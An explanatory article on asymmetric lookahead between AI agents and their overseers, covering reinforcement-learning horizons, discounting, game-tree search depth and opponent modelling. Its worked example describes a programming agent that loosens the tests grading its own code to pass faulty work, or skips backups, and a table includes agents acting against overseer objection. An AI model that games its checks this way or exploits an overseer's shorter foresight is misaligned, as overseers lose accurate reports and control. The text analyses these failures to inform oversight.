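# Asymmetric Lookahead Between AI Agents and Their Human Overseers

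## What it means for one side to look further ahead

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions, such as editing files, sending messages or moving pieces on a board, to achieve a goal. Its overseer judges those actions and can reward, correct or stop the agent. The overseer may be a person, a team, or a second program that grades on people's behalf. Both agent and overseer have to judge actions partly by consequences that have not happened yet. Their lookahead is asymmetric when one foresees a consequence that the other misses.

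Either side can see further ahead. A warehouse manager knows that the boxes a robot is stacking in front of a fire door will fail next month's inspection, while the robot's program contains nothing about inspections. The usual example of an AI seeing further is AlphaGo, the program that played the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in their second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game how good it was. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training agents whose strategies people may be unable to follow, points out that no human overseer could have predicted the move's advantage. This did no harm in Go because the rules define winning exactly. When a reward only approximates what people want, the overseer often cannot tell whether a baffling action is brilliant or exploits a fault in the grading.

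### Four quantities behind one phrase

"Looking ahead" can refer to at least four different things. One is lookahead depth, also called the planning horizon, which is the number of steps of consequences that a player or agent works out before choosing. A chess program that examines replies and counter-replies eight moves deep has a lookahead depth of eight. Tasks differ in how much depth they require. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines a task's "effective planning window" as the smallest number of steps a planner must consider to be sure of choosing optimally. More depth does not always help. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* shows that when a planner has to estimate from data how its world works, planning over a shorter horizon can beat planning over the true one, because a longer horizon makes it easier to fit the plan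 to errors in the estimate.

In reinforcement learning, a program is trained by trying actions and receiving numbers called rewards, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The optimisation horizon of this training is how many actions the algorithm credits for each reward, counting back from the action that directly earned it. With a horizon of one, only that action gets credit, while a horizon of five also credits the four actions before it.

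The goal horizon is how far into the future an agent cares about outcomes, regardless of what its training rewarded. An agent cares about an outcome, in this sense, if it chooses differently when that outcome is at stake. The evaluation window is the span of consequences the overseer observes before finalizing its grade.

Any of these can be long while another is short. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds that store one number for each combination of position and action. Training can make these numbers reflect rewards some 500 steps away, but to choose a move, the agent only compares the numbers for its current square. Its optimisation horizon is long, but its lookahead depth is zero. Conversely, a chess program may look twenty moves ahead, but its goal doesn't extend past checkmate.

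A model can also have a short optimisation horizon and a very long goal horizon. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. It could learn the goal "maximise gold coins over all time", since a model with that goal may do just as well in the ten minutes that count. He compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected for concern about the next trillion years, though some people have that concern anyway.

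The evaluation window and the optimisation horizon are easy to confuse because the window limits the horizon. In Carlsmith's example, if a training run lasts from January to July, no consequence more than six months after an action can have shaped the model by actually happening. Within that limit, the two can vary independently. Farquhar and colleagues gave two groups of agents the same rewards. In one group, training also credited a late reward to earlier steps, and in the other it did not. The overseer watched both groups for the same length of time, and only the optimisation horizon differed.

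### Discounting and episodes

Most reinforcement learning sets the optimisation horizon with a single number, the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. What the learner maximises is then a discounted sum:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present action, r₂ is the reward one step later, and so on. When γ = 0, every term after the first is zero, so the learner considers only the immediate reward. When γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 five steps away counts as 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

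If every reward were 1, the sum would come to 1/(1−γ), and researchers call this number the effective horizon. It is 2 steps at γ = 0.5, 4 steps at γ = 0.75 and 500 at γ = 0.998. The formula has a more concrete reading, which *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) illustrates with a robot that can break down. Valuing the future at γ per step gives the same result as not discounting at all in a process that stops with probability 1−γ at every step. Such a process lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. (*Bridging RL Theory and Practice* uses "effective horizon" for something else, a quantity that governs how much experience a learner needs.)

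A discount factor has no sharp cutoff, although the word "horizon" suggests one. At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10 steps, but about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore uses a stricter measure, the number of steps after which at most a chosen fraction ε of the weight remains. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 5%, that number is 29. A large enough reward or penalty can influence a learner from well past its effective horizon, which matters in the worked example below.

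No value of γ suits every task. According to *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, for every effective horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Samiei and colleagues found that the best horizon varied even among ordinary tasks. When they placed 40 rewards in two tight clusters, agents did best with an effective horizon of about 16 steps. The best horizon rose to about 32 steps when the same rewards were spread out, and a task with a distant, large reward that expired called for 128. An agent can also plan with a different discount from the one its designers use to judge it. *POMRL* (2022) treats the two as separate and looks for the planning discount that loses the least when judged by the designers' discount.

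Episodes are meant to set a sharp limit on how far ahead training rewards an agent for looking. An episode is one self-contained run of training, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, and rewards that come after it should add nothing to the credit of actions taken in it, even at γ = 1. Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive" episode, the natural-looking unit that designers choose to call an episode, from the "incentivized" episode, the period over which training actually penalises a model for failing to optimise. In his example, an agent can each day either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The designers may call a day an episode, but if their algorithm pushes the agent towards giving the reward to the next day's agent, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. Language models are a real example, because they train by predicting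 one fragment of text at a time, so each prediction looks like its own episode, but with the usual architecture, training also rewards them for computing things that help with later fragments.

Usage also varies among people who build agents from language models. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task and a session as one continuous interaction with a user. One session may hold several episodes, and one episode may run across several sessions if the system keeps its state. An overseer who grades by the session may therefore stop evaluating in the middle of a task.

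### The "time horizon" of AI models

Another horizon often comes up in discussions of AI progress, but it measures none of the above. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports a 50% time horizon for each model. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In a May 2026 notice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reports that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

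The 50% time horizon measures task difficulty in human working time. According to METR, it does not measure how long a model can run on its own, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is a much smaller step for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. A note by METR (2026) on the measure's limits puts time horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than for software.

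An agent can have a long time horizon in this sense with very little foresight. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems. Nobody could plan that work from the start, but an agent that reacts well to each new failure could finish it while looking only a step or two ahead. Conversely, a chess program looks many moves ahead but could not complete a one-minute programming task.

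### A consequence five steps away

To see how the discount factor and the evaluation window interact, suppose a programming agent can do two things it should not.

The *shortcut* is to skip a backup. This saves time and earns a reward of 1 now, but five steps later the data is lost, for a reward of −10. The *set-up* is to loosen the tests that will later grade the agent's own code. This takes effort, for a reward of −1 now, but five steps later the code passes and the overseer records a reward of 5. The code is faulty, though, and its true value to the people who rely on it is −10. If the agent takes neither option, it earns 0. The set-up fits what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, an undesired plan that earns high reward only when at least two steps are combined. Here the agent has to loosen the tests and then submit code that exploits them.

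In the first case, the evaluation window stays open through step five, so every reward in the example is recorded. A learner then values the shortcut at 1 − 10γ⁵ and the set-up at −1 + 5γ⁵, and adopts any action with a positive value.

| γ | Value of the shortcut | Value of the set-up | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | Shortcut |
| 0.5 | +0.69 | −0.84 | Shortcut |
| 0.6 | +0.22 | −0.61 | Shortcut |
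| 0.7 | −0.68 | −0.16 | Neither |
| 0.8 | −2.28 | +0.64 | Set-up |
| 0.9 | −4.90 | +1.95 | Set-up |
| 1 | −9.00 | +4.00 | Set-up |

The learner avoids the shortcut when 10γ⁵ exceeds 1, or above γ ≈ 0.63. It adopts the set-up when 5γ⁵ exceeds 1, or above γ ≈ 0.72. Between these values, it takes neither the shortcut nor the set-up. At γ = 0.7, the effective horizon is 3.3 steps, but the penalty at step five still deters the learner because it is ten times the shortcut's reward.

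This arithmetic leaves out the set-up's true value of −10. A more far-sighted learner avoids the shortcut because the overseer records its result at step five correctly, and adopts the set-up because the overseer records its result at that step incorrectly. If the overseer recorded −10 for the faulty code, the learner would reject the set-up at every γ.

A middling discount factor is safe here only because of the numbers in the example. For an action that trades an amount a now against an amount b that arrives n steps later, the threshold is γ = (a/b)^(1/n). If the set-up's recorded reward rises from 5 to 10, both thresholds are about 0.63 and the safe band disappears. If it rises to 20, the learner adopts the set-up from about 0.55 upwards, so over some range it both takes the shortcut and adopts the set-up. With the original rewards, the band also disappears if the lost data comes to light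 after ten steps instead of five, because the shortcut stays attractive up to γ ≈ 0.79, by which point the learner already adopts the set-up. Even where the band survives, longer delays narrow it. With both consequences fifty steps away, it runs from about 0.955 to 0.968. To find the band, a designer would need to know the size and timing of the harms in advance, and a designer who knew that much could probably forbid them outright.

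In other tasks, learners that look a moderate distance ahead choose worse than those that look less far or further. Samiei and colleagues describe a fork where the left branch pays 10 at once, while the right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. With a discount factor of γ, the right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very short-sighted learner goes left because it gives the 50 little weight. A far-sighted one goes left because the loss nearly cancels the gain. A learner in between goes right because it gives enough weight to the 50 but too little to the loss that follows.

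If the evaluation window closes before step five, the only recorded reward for the shortcut is +1, so the learner takes it at every γ, including γ = 1. Closing the window early also removes the set-up's reward, and with it any reason to loosen the tests, so a short window has the same effect on the learner as γ = 0. The two differ for the overseer, because one who trains at γ = 0 but keeps watching will at least find out about the lost data and can change the rewards before the next round of training.

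A penalty at the moment of action works at any discount factor. If the overseer foresees the lost data and subtracts 10 when the agent skips the backup, the shortcut is worth −9 even at γ = 0, and any penalty above 1 would be enough. The same remedy works against the set-up, where a learner with γ = 1 requires a penalty above 4 for loosening the tests. Farquhar and colleagues use the term non-myopic approval for rewards that reflect the overseer's prediction of what an action will lead to. The foresight in these rewards comes entirely from the overseer.

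### Who foresees the consequence

The remaining question is which side predicts the consequence before the agent acts. In the table below, "sees" means only that a side predicts the consequence. An agent may predict harm and be indifferent to it, and an agent that predicts nothing may still loosen its tests because past training rewarded it for doing so. Real cases will often be mixed, since each side may predict one consequence of an action and miss another.

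| Agent | Overseer | Typical failure | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees | Sees | A conflict of aims: both know what will follow, and the agent goes ahead because it wants the outcome and the overseer cannot or does not stop it | The agent loosens the tests although the overseer objects |
| Does not see | Sees | A blunder: the agent walks into harm unless the overseer steps in or penalises the action in time | The agent skips the backup before the overseer can intervene |
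| Sees | Does not see | Misplaced approval: the overseer accepts a plan whose later steps it cannot follow, or forbids a good one for the same reason | The overseer accepts the looser tests as a harmless tidy-up |
| Does not see | Does not see | An accident: the harm surprises everyone, and if the recorded reward was high, training makes a repeat more likely | The data disappears after the grade is final, and the agent learns to skip backups |

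## How much search depth is worth in games

The value of lookahead depth is easiest to measure in board games. The rules determine the position after each move and who has won, so researchers can play two copies of one program against each other and vary only how far ahead each one searches. They measure depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one side.

### Depth-limited minimax

Minimax, the standard way to search a two-player game, assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the player. In a chess example from *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021), minimax chooses a move that wins a pawn whatever the opponent does, rather than one that wins a rook against nearly every reply but loses a queen to one.

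In principle, minimax follows every line of play to the end of the game. Chess has far too many lines for that, so a program stops after a fixed number of plies, d, and uses an evaluation function to estimate the value of each position at that depth. A crude evaluation function adds up the program's pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a bishop 3 and a queen 9, and subtracts the opponent's total.

Suppose the player can choose move A or move B, the opponent has two replies to each, and the player then has two further moves. Positive numbers favour the player.

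| Move | Reply | Evaluation after the reply (2 plies) | Evaluations after the player's next move (3 plies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +4 | +4 or +3 |
| A | A2 | −2 | −3 or +5 |
| B | B1 | +1 | +1 or 0 |
| B | B2 | +2 | +2 or −1 |

With d = 2, the program generates the four positions after the replies, evaluates them and backs the values up. The opponent would answer A with A2, so A is worth −2. The opponent would answer B with B1, so B is worth +1, and the program plays B.

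With d = 3, the program evaluates the eight positions one ply further on. The player moves last and takes the higher number in each row, which makes the four replies worth +4, +5, +1 and +2. The opponent then takes the lower number for each move, so A is worth +4, B is worth +1, and the program now plays A. The two-ply search chose wrongly because the evaluation function scored A2 at −2, which did not account for the player's strong answer one ply later.

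Each extra ply multiplies the work. With 30 legal moves per turn, a four-ply search ends in 810,000 positions and an eight-ply search in about 656 billion. Programs avoid much of this work by using alpha-beta pruning. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes this as abandoning a move once one reply proves it worse than a move already examined. If the two-ply search above examines B first, finds it worth +1, and then evaluates A2, it can drop A without evaluating A1. This pruning never changes the value of the chosen move.

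### The horizon effect

Stopping the search at a fixed depth causes a mistake that the computer scientist Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in the 1970s. Suppose a program searches three plies and has a trapped bishop that it cannot save. After any quiet move, the opponent captures the bishop at ply 2, for a score of −3. But the program can push a pawn that threatens the enemy queen, and the opponent has to use ply 2 to capture the pawn. The search ends after the program's next move, at ply 3, with the bishop still on the board. That line scores −1, so the program gives up the pawn.

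On the next turn the bishop is still trapped, so the program sacrifices a second pawn if it can. When it runs out of delaying moves, it loses the bishop as well, for a total of −5. Accepting the loss at the start would have kept the total at −3.

Searching somewhat deeper does not fix this. A five-ply search finds that one sacrifice only delays the capture to ply 4, for a score of −4. But two sacrifices in a row delay it to ply 6, and that line scores −2, so the program still begins by giving up a pawn. It takes a six-ply search to find that the quiet move is best. The usual remedy is quiescence search, which continues past the normal limit wherever captures or other forcing moves are pending and applies the evaluation function only once the position has settled. This helps with captures, but a slow loss that involves no forcing moves can still lie past the limit.

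### What one more ply is worth

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a draw as half a point. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 76%, and a 50-point lead gives about 57%.

In 1982 Ken Thompson had his program Belle, then the world computer chess champion, play copies of itself that searched one ply less. Each extra ply was worth 246 rating points on average, and the gain did not shrink between three plies and eight. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects this result and later ones. The last row below gives the result of Heinz's own experiment after he enlarged it.

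| Year | Program | Deepest search (plies) | Games per match | Elo gained per ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 8 | 20 | 246 |
| 1983 | Belle | 9 | 20 | 217 |
| 1990 | Hitech | 9 | 16 | 195 |
| 1990 | Lotech | 9 | 16 | 232 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 9 | 20 | 228 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 9 | 80 | 200 |
| 2001 | Fritz 6 | 12 | 3,000 | 169 at 6 plies, 84 at 12 |

Most researchers expected the gain from deeper search to shrink as depth increased, but for nearly twenty years the data did not clearly show this. Heinz argued that the early matches were too short to settle the question. If one side scores 75% in 20 games, the 95% confidence interval for its true winning rate runs from about 56% to 94%, or roughly 40 to 480 Elo points. He estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games. His first run, of 17,150 games between copies of the commercial program Fritz 6, established diminishing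 returns with 95% confidence. The enlarged run of 24,000 games found that the gain fell by half between 6 and 12 plies. As both copies searched deeper, the one with the greater depth won less often and drew more often, while its loss rate hardly changed.

How often a deeper search changes the program's choice of move is less clear. Heinz reports that the programs Crafty and DarkThought still switched to a new best move about 15% of the time at depths of 14 to 16 plies. When researchers later ran Crafty to 20 plies, the chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth. Even if the rate of switching held steady, Elo gains could still shrink, since the new move may be only slightly better than the old one.

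Figures for later engines are rougher. A contributor to a forum thread, *Computer Chess Strength*, put the gain at about 50 Elo per ply. This is not directly comparable with Thompson's results, because later engines skip most of the moves at each level, which makes an extra ply faster to search but less reliable. Gains per doubling of computing speed are a little easier to compare. Self-play experiments put them at 156 points in 1988 and 109 in 1994. The blog post *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) gives the accepted figure as 50 in about 2004 and 30 in 2014. These numbers come from different programs and methods, but together they suggest that the gain has shrunk.

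### Losses a few moves deep

Search depth matters enormously in some positions and not at all in others, a difference that an average gain per ply doesn't show. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, counted positions in which a single bad move gives the opponent a forced win within a few plies. They call the position after such a move a trap. A trap's level, k, is the depth of the opponent's win, and a minimax search of k + 1 plies is certain to find it.

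Researchers stopped 200 grandmaster games at several points and searched for traps of up to level 5. After 47 plies, about 12% of the positions contained one. In games generated by mixing random moves with a chess program's choices, 15% did. A grandmaster will normally avoid moves that fall into these traps, but a player who searches one ply too few cannot tell them from other moves, and an opponent who sees further can steer the game towards them. Such traps are rare or absent in Go, because the winner is whoever controls more of the board and no single capture ends the game.

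Traps cause particular trouble for programs that search by sampling. The best-known method, UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), builds its tree one position at a time. On each pass it starts from the current position and works downwards, choosing at every step the move i with the highest value of

average result of i + c·√(log n / nᵢ)

where n is the number of visits to the present position and nᵢ the number of visits to move i. The average favours moves that have done well so far, the second term favours moves that the search has neglected, and the constant c sets the balance. When UCT reaches a new position it estimates the value, adds the estimate to the averages of all the positions on the path, and starts again. The resulting tree is narrow and runs deep along the promising lines.

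Ramanujan and colleagues found that UCT missed chess traps at level 5 and beyond. On a scale where −1 is a certain loss, it scored one level-7 trap at +0.004 and its top-rated move at +0.011. This is largely because UCT averages results. If the opponent has 30 replies, of which one wins outright and the rest lead to even positions, the average is about −0.03, while the minimax value is −1. With enough passes, UCT concentrates on the winning reply and its average approaches −1. But when the researchers started UCT inside the trap and let it visit ten times as many positions as minimax needed, its estimate usually stayed above −0.15.

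When UCT faced a level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95% of its effort on positions more than seven plies deep, some of them as deep as 20. So a search can go much deeper than its opponent's and still miss a nearby loss, because it has examined only a few lines. These results predate the use of trained neural networks to evaluate positions and propose moves. AlphaZero combined such networks with a similar tree search and played chess at a superhuman level, so the weakness comes from poorly guided sampling, not from sampling itself.

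### When deeper search chooses worse

Around 1980, several researchers, including Dana Nau, found that in certain artificial games minimax chose worse moves the deeper it searched, even though it examined every line. They called this lookahead pathology.

Suppose every position in a game is either a win or a loss for the side to move, which always has two moves. Exactly one move keeps the win from a won position, and both moves lose from a lost one. If the evaluation function misjudges each position with probability 0.1, independently of its other errors, a one-ply search that breaks ties at random will pick the winning move from a won position 90% of the time.

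If the program searches two plies further before it evaluates, it can recognise that a position is lost only by evaluating both of the moves from it correctly, and each evaluation has its own chance of error. The backed-up value of either move at the start is then wrong about 17% of the time, and the program picks the right move 83% of the time. Two more plies lower that success rate to about 73%. Accuracy falls because minimax selects the extreme values at every level, and here those values are often mistakes.

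This game differs from chess in two ways. Its evaluation errors are independent, whereas chess positions within a few plies of each other tend to have similar merits and similar evaluation errors. Every won position also has only one good move. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, tested which features matter most. Pathology was worst in games with many moves per turn, little similarity between nearby positions, and an evaluation function that could return only a few distinct values. They also found it in some situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player. They concluded that it was more common than researchers had thought, though it is plainly not the rule in chess, since Belle's rating did not fall when Thompson added plies. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path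 Finding* (2006) describes it as a practical problem for route-finding programs, which have no opponent.

More search can also lead to worse choices when the search works by sampling, as UCT does. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, generated games with an adjustable "critical rate", the chance that any move other than a designated good one throws away a won position. They gave UCT between 10 and 100,000 passes per move. At a critical rate of 1, more passes led to worse choices under every setting they tried. At 0.9 this depended on the settings, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Ordinary minimax also showed this pathology, mainly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

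They also proved that UCT can deteriorate even with a perfect evaluation function, if c is large enough. The search then spreads evenly over the tree. Deep in the tree, the proportion of won positions is nearly the same below a good move as below a bad one, so the two moves end up with similar averages. The proof requires a c of around 330 for a search of 100 passes, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues had found 0.4 to work best in chess. In the experiments, the effect appeared at much lower values than the proof requires.

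Chess looks surprisingly unforgiving on this measure. Using the engine Stockfish, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40–50% of sampled positions had a critical rate above 0.9. But they ignored draws and counted even a slight advantage as a win. A harmless move that shifts the score from just above zero to just below it therefore counts as a blunder, so the true proportion is probably lower.

### How far people plan

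Chess is too complex for anyone to infer a player's planning depth from the moves. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions.

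The researchers fitted a search program to each person's moves. The program scores positions by counting patterns such as three in a row, then extends the line that looks best. In their example, black has two candidate moves, scored 2.3 and 1.8. The program extends the first, finds a white reply that cuts its value to 0.3, and turns to the second. To imitate human error, the program adds noise to its scores, discards lines that look poor and randomly ignores some patterns. Fitted to 40 people who played each other, it predicted 41% of their moves in positions not used for fitting, far better than chance.

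Planning depth here means the length of the sequence of moves that the program rates best for both sides. For most people the estimate was 4 to 6 moves, or two or three of their own moves with the opponent's replies. This is probably too high. It exceeds what participants reported and what earlier studies found, and the later moves in the sequence are only loosely planned. The program also tends to keep searching after its choice is settled, and the estimated depth fell when the researchers added a rule to stop it.

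The changes in depth are more trustworthy than its absolute level. Thirty people who practised over five sessions gained 90 Elo points. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of these points and overlooking fewer patterns accounts for 46. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version. In another experiment, players with 20 seconds per move planned further than players with 5 seconds but played no better, possibly because they also overlooked more patterns.

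People look fewer moves ahead when a game is unfamiliar. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, asked 238 people to judge, from the rules alone, who was likely to win each of 121 new board games. A model that simulates about six quick games, looking one step ahead at each move, explained 81% of the variation in their average answers. A version that searched about five steps ahead explained 65%. People also adapt their search depth to the task. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people solved puzzles that required plans of one to eight steps, and at every level a planner with just the required depth best matched their first attempt.

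Researchers have long disputed whether expert chess players owe their strength to deeper search or to better pattern recognition. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, time pressure and counting backwards hurt experts more than novices, which suggests that search matters. But other studies found no difference in how far the two groups searched. There is still no detailed model of how people plan in chess.

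### Why depth needs good evaluation and known rules

A player with a perfect evaluation function needs only one ply, since it can rate the result of each move and take the best, while a player who can search to the end of the game needs no evaluation function. Real players fall in between, and searching deeper partly makes up for their poor judgement. This may be why Lotech, a version of Hitech with some of its chess knowledge removed, gained more from each extra ply than Hitech did, although with 16 games per match the difference could be chance. But the pathological games show that depth makes up for poor judgement only if the evaluations at the end of the search are accurate enough, or their errors similar enough, that the result is still reliable after repeated comparison and selection.

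Searching deeper also helps only as far as the player can predict the results of its moves. A chess program knows the rules exactly, so it can work out the position after any sequence of moves without error. If a planner's model is right about each step with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent, a ten-step prediction is entirely right about 60% of the time and a twenty-step prediction about 36%. This is one reason planners that estimate their model from data can do better with a shorter horizon.

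Hidden information causes a different kind of failure. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) describes a small game of Battleships in which a player needs at least three more turns to win. A naive search starts only from the positions that are possible given what the player knows, and in all of these the player's own ships are where they really are. The search therefore assumes that the opponent also knows where they are, and predicts defeat in two turns whatever the player does. As a result, the program plays at random, although in the real game it shoots first and has a good chance of winning. Searching deeper from the same starting point would not help. The program has to include the positions that the opponent still considers possible, even those that the player knows to be false.

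## How a player who sees further exploits one who sees less

Minimax assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so a program that relies on it makes the same move against a beginner as against a champion. This is safe, but it misses chances to exploit an opponent's predictable mistakes. To exploit them, the program needs a model of the opponent. The simplest model consists of how far the opponent searches and how it evaluates the positions where its search stops.

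### Opponent-model search

In 1993 two research groups, one in Haifa and one in Maastricht, independently developed the same way of using such a model. The method, now known as opponent-model search, works like minimax at the player's own turns. At the opponent's turns, it runs the search the opponent would run and assumes the opponent will play the move that search selects, even if a better one exists. Beyond the depth the opponent can reach, it goes back to assuming the best reply.

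Suppose the opponent evaluates each position right after its own reply, while the player sees one ply further. Higher scores favour the player, so the opponent picks the reply it scores lowest.

| Move | Reply | What the opponent sees (right after the reply) | What the player sees (one ply later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 0 | +1 |
| A | A2 | +1 | +2 |
| B | B1 | −3 | +6 |
| B | B2 | 0 | −1 |

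Using the last column, minimax rates A at +1 and B at −1, so it plays A. But this opponent uses the third column, so after B it will choose B1, which captures a bishop but lets the player win the queen on the next move. B is therefore worth +6 against this opponent, and opponent-model search plays it.

If the opponent turns out to see one ply further, it will answer B with B2, and the player gets −1 instead of the +1 that A guaranteed. Donkers's 2003 doctoral thesis defines two measures for such gambles. The risk is how far the player's result falls below the minimax value if the opponent finds the best reply. The possible gain is how far the predicted result exceeds the minimax value. Here the risk is 2 and the possible gain is 5, so B is better than A on average if the player is more than about 29% sure that the opponent is shallow.

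Gao, Iida and colleagues (2001), in *Strategies Anticipating a Difference in Search Depth using Opponent-Model Search*, adapted opponent-model search to a player who searches D plies and knows that the opponent searches only d. Their experiments in Othello confirmed that such a player can gain by deliberately choosing a line that is not objectively best. Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues (1993), in *Potential Applications of Opponent-Model Search*, found that an impetuous opponent is at the same disadvantage as one that searches less deeply, so the disadvantage need not come from a lack of ability.

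The opponent may also have a model of the player. *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) therefore defines an opponent model recursively, as the opponent's evaluation function together with the opponent's model of the player. Minimax is the special case in which each side assumes the other is like itself. The more general method takes more computation because a program can prune its search only under certain conditions.

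Seeing further helps a player more than knowing the opponent. *Opponent-Model Search in Bao* (Donkers, van den Herik and Uiterwijk, 2004) reports tournaments in Bao, a game from Tanzania and Zanzibar in which players sow counters around rows of holes. One side, North, always used a six-ply minimax search. The other, South, used various methods, and when it used opponent-model search, it had North's exact evaluation function. Each row below combines 2,000 games between players with five evaluation functions of different quality.

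| South's method | South's own search (plies) | Search that South attributes to North (plies) | Games South won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 6 | – | 49% |
| Minimax | 8 | – | 63% |
| Opponent-model search | 6 | 5 | 50% |
| Opponent-model search | 6 | 6 | 53% |
| Opponent-model search | 8 | 5 | 60% |
| Opponent-model search | 8 | 6 | 68% |

Without extra depth, a perfect model of North raised South's share of wins by only about four percentage points. Two extra plies with no model raised it by 14 points. Adding a correct model to those plies raised it another five points, but a model that underestimated North's search by one ply made South do worse than plain minimax at the same depth. A model can also hurt South when South overrates a position that North judges correctly, because the model predicts that North will allow the position and South then plays toward it.

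### When a deliberate mistake pays

Chess commentators mark bad moves with "?" and excellent ones with "!". Jansen (1990) points out in *Problematic Positions and Speculative Play* that only the first mark can describe the game itself. A bad move can turn a win into a draw, but no move can turn a lost position into a draw or a win, because the value of a position already assumes the best play. A player in a lost position needs the opponent to make a mistake, and can choose moves that make one more likely. Jansen calls choosing such moves speculative play.

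Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, worked out when it is worth making a bad move on purpose. In his model the player knows the true value of every position. The opponent makes a mistake with probability p, and the player wrongly predicts whether it will do so with probability ε. If Λ is the cost of the opponent's typical mistake divided by the cost of the player's deliberate one, speculation beats correct play when

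Λ > q(1 − q) / [(1 − 2ε) p(1 − p)], where q = p + ε − 2pε

Here q is the probability that the player predicts a mistake. With perfect prediction the condition reduces to Λ > 1, so the opponent's mistake only has to be larger than the player's. If the opponent errs half the time and the player mispredicts a quarter of its moves, the opponent's mistakes have to be at least twice as large. If the opponent errs a tenth of the time, they have to be almost five times as large. Once ε reaches one half, the predictions are no better than guesses and speculation is never worthwhile. Speculation works best against opponents of medium strength, since strong ones seldom make mistakes and weak ones make them even when the player doesn't speculate.

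Jansen tested this on an endgame in which a king and queen should beat a king and rook. A computer with a complete database of the endgame played the rook's side and tried to delay defeat. In 24 games by masters and grandmasters, the side with the queen erred about once every three moves, and each error lengthened the win by 2.24 moves on average. Under the formula, the computer can give up only about one move at a time if it mispredicts a quarter of the time. Consistent with this, early versions that could give up as many as three moves did no better than a program choosing at random among the best moves. A more careful version induced larger average errors in human players than a standard database program did.

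When several moves are equally good, a player can speculate by choosing the most confusing one without giving up a better move. In the Bao tournaments, South won 54% of its games at six plies when it used its model of North only to choose among moves that minimax rated equal, slightly more than when it used the model freely.

### Hidden information and commitment

Chess and Bao players can see the whole board, but in auctions, negotiations and security work, each side knows things that the other does not. A player's best move in one situation then depends on what it would do in others. For example, a poker player who bets only with good cards shows the opponent when to fold. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) extended the study of opponents with limited lookahead to such games.

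One of their two players is rational and takes the whole game into account. The other has a lookahead depth of k and an evaluation function h. When the limited player has to act, it may be unable to tell which of several positions it is in. It gives each available action a the score

score(a) = Σₛ P(s) · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · h(s′)

The first sum runs over the positions s that the limited player might be in, each weighted by its probability P(s). The second runs over the positions s′ that lie k levels further down, each weighted by the probability of reaching it from s after action a. These probabilities depend on chance, on the rational player's strategy, and on the moves that the limited player expects to make in between, which it picks to maximize the score. The limited player then takes an action with the highest score. On its next turn it looks k levels ahead from its new position, and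 it may abandon its earlier plan because it can now see positions that it could not see before.

The rational player uses a commitment strategy, fixing its whole plan before the limited player responds. Kroer and Sandholm also consider equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, but the limited player would have to reason about the entire game to find one.

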